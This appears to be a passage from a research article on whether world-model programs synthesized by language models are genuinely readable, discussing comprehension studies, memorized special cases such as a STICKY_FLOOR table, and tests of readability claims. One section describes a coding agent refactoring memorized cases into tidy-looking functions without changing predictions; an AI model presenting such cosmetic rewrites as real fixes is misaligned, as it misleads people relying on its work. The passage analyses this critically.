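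In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well 35 students, academics and developers understood short Java methods. They planted errors in code the participants had written themselves, code they had produced with a language model, and code they had never seen.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time | Share of marked errors that were false alarms |
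|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

A world model from a refinement loop is most like the unseen code, because no person helped write it. Even this comparison favors the world model, because the participants knew that the code contained errors and had a description of what it should do. Someone reading a world model may have no description of the environment.

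Beginners find such code much harder to understand. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), they showed that they understood it in only 52 of 160 tasks, and they failed more often when the code had bugs.

### The case for visible special cases

A memorized case is still easier to inspect and remove in code than in a neural network. Someone who suspects `STICKY_FLOOR` can see exactly which moves it covers and delete it in a few seconds. A network that had memorized the same two bumps would usually store them across many weights that also affect other predictions.

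Tang and colleagues built an agent that adapts to new environments by editing its code. *PoE-World* deletes experts whose weights fall below a threshold, and Khan and colleagues' method pushes the weights of invalid laws toward zero. The last two methods depend on a program made of separate parts, and they don't reliably single out memorized cases.

A special case can also be the most cautious way to record something nobody understands. After one fall at (7, 3), a rule that all of row 3 is trapped would make predictions about many cells the agent has never entered, while a branch for that one fall changes far fewer predictions. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (2026) similarly records transitions generated by a language model in a table, grouping them by state and action and counting the outcomes for each pair. The paper describes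 the table as "deliberately simple and inspectable" and leaves the search for rules to a later step.

This works because the paper presents the table as evidence and not as a set of rules. The table in the grid program could do the same with another name and comment:

```python
# Cause unknown. Each seen once, while the agent carried the key.
UNEXPLAINED = {((5, 3), "left"), ((6, 8), "down")}
```

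A reader now knows where the synthesizer failed to find a rule. The comment also strongly hints at where to look, since only the pickup code, the wall rule and the door rule test for the carried key.

But the table marks only the places where the agent ran into the error. When the agent carries the key, the program gets 37 of the 39 possible moves into a wall wrong, and nothing marks those 37. Deleting the table makes the other two wrong as well, because the fault is in the wall rule's condition. The argument that special cases are visible and removable therefore holds well for literal branches and tables, but much less well for extra preconditions and fitted constants.

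### Long programs

The defense also assumes that someone reads the relevant line, which becomes less likely as programs grow. *PoE-World*'s model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes its predictors as interpretable, yet one of its chess models can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code.

Suppose a program contains 20 memorized cases and a reader has a 66.9% chance of finding each one, the rate for unseen code in Oertel and colleagues' experiment. The reader would miss between six and seven on average, and would find all 20 only about once in 3,000 attempts. The real rate could be higher if the cases contain conspicuous coordinates, or lower if the reader has already read 3,000 lines of code.

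Dividing a long program into small functions makes each function easier to understand, but not necessarily the whole program. To predict one attribute of one object in *PoE-World*, a reader has to find every expert that applies and combine their weighted predictions. Removing an expert can also distort the combined predictions, because the system fitted all the weights together. Khan and colleagues' two conflicting laws about skeletons, for example, are both easy to read, but neither is true by itself, and the prediction depends on their weights.

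A short program can be wrong too, but its faults are easier to notice. A reader of WorldCoder's much shorter model of the same game could probably see fairly quickly that nothing in it stopped the player from flying.

### Tidy names without a rule

Coding agents can easily make memorized cases look better organized. For example, one might move the table lookup in the grid program into its own function:

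```python
def held_by_sticky_floor(position, action):
    """Return True if sticky floor holds the agent in place."""
    return (position, action) in STICKY_FLOOR
```

The lines are now easier to understand, but the program makes the same predictions as before. A reader may well expect sticky floor in the same two places on a new layout.

Refactoring, in the strict sense, changes code without changing what it does, so it can't cure overfitting. Replacing a memorized case with the true rule must change the program's predictions for some states outside the record, unless the memorized case caused no errors there. A simple way to check a rewrite is to run the old and new versions on layouts with a wall moved. If they agree on every move, including moves into walls with and without the key, the agent has probably only tidied the code.

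### How to test a claim of readability

Each meaning of "readable" needs its own test, because the correct answers come from different places:

| Claim | Task for the reader | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand each line | Explain what a given line does | The code |
| People can predict the output | Give the program's next state | A run of the program |
| People can state the rules | Write down what stops the agent | The environment's true rules |
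| People can foresee new states | Give the environment's next state on a new layout | A run of the environment |

The choice of states matters as much when testing readers as when testing programs. On the layout with the shifted wall, a reader who always answers that the agent moves is right 84% of the time, so the questions should cover every rule and include about as many blocked moves as free ones. They should also cover what happens when only one variable changes. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people how a mathematical formula behaves as one of its variables varies. On the grid, asking about the same move with and without the key would show whether readers had noticed the extra condition in the wall rule.

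A control group should answer the questions about the environment without seeing the code. Most people can guess that walls block an agent, so someone who reads the code may score well without having learned anything from it. Another group could receive the recorded transitions instead, which would show whether people learn more from the code than from the data used to synthesize it. Unfamiliar rules and neutral names would make guessing harder.

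Readers' ratings are a poor substitute for these tests. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate a model's output. Oertel and colleagues found that people who rated their own understanding higher found errors faster, so ratings have some value. But about half of their participants rated self-written and generated code equally, even though the group did worse overall on the generated code.

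Language models would be cheaper test readers than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict the output without using the explanation. A language model given `step_list` might answer questions about walls from its knowledge of gridworlds. Asking a second copy of the model the same questions without the code would show how much it could guess, but not whether people would learn the same things from the code as the model does.

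The most direct test of whether readers can find memorized cases would adapt Oertel and colleagues' design. Researchers could start with a correct world model, plant memorized cases of all four forms, and leave in some genuine exceptions such as the trapdoor. They would then count the planted cases that readers found and the genuine exceptions that readers wrongly rejected. Repeating this with programs of 50, 500 and 4,000 lines would show at what length readers can no longer reliably find the planted cases.
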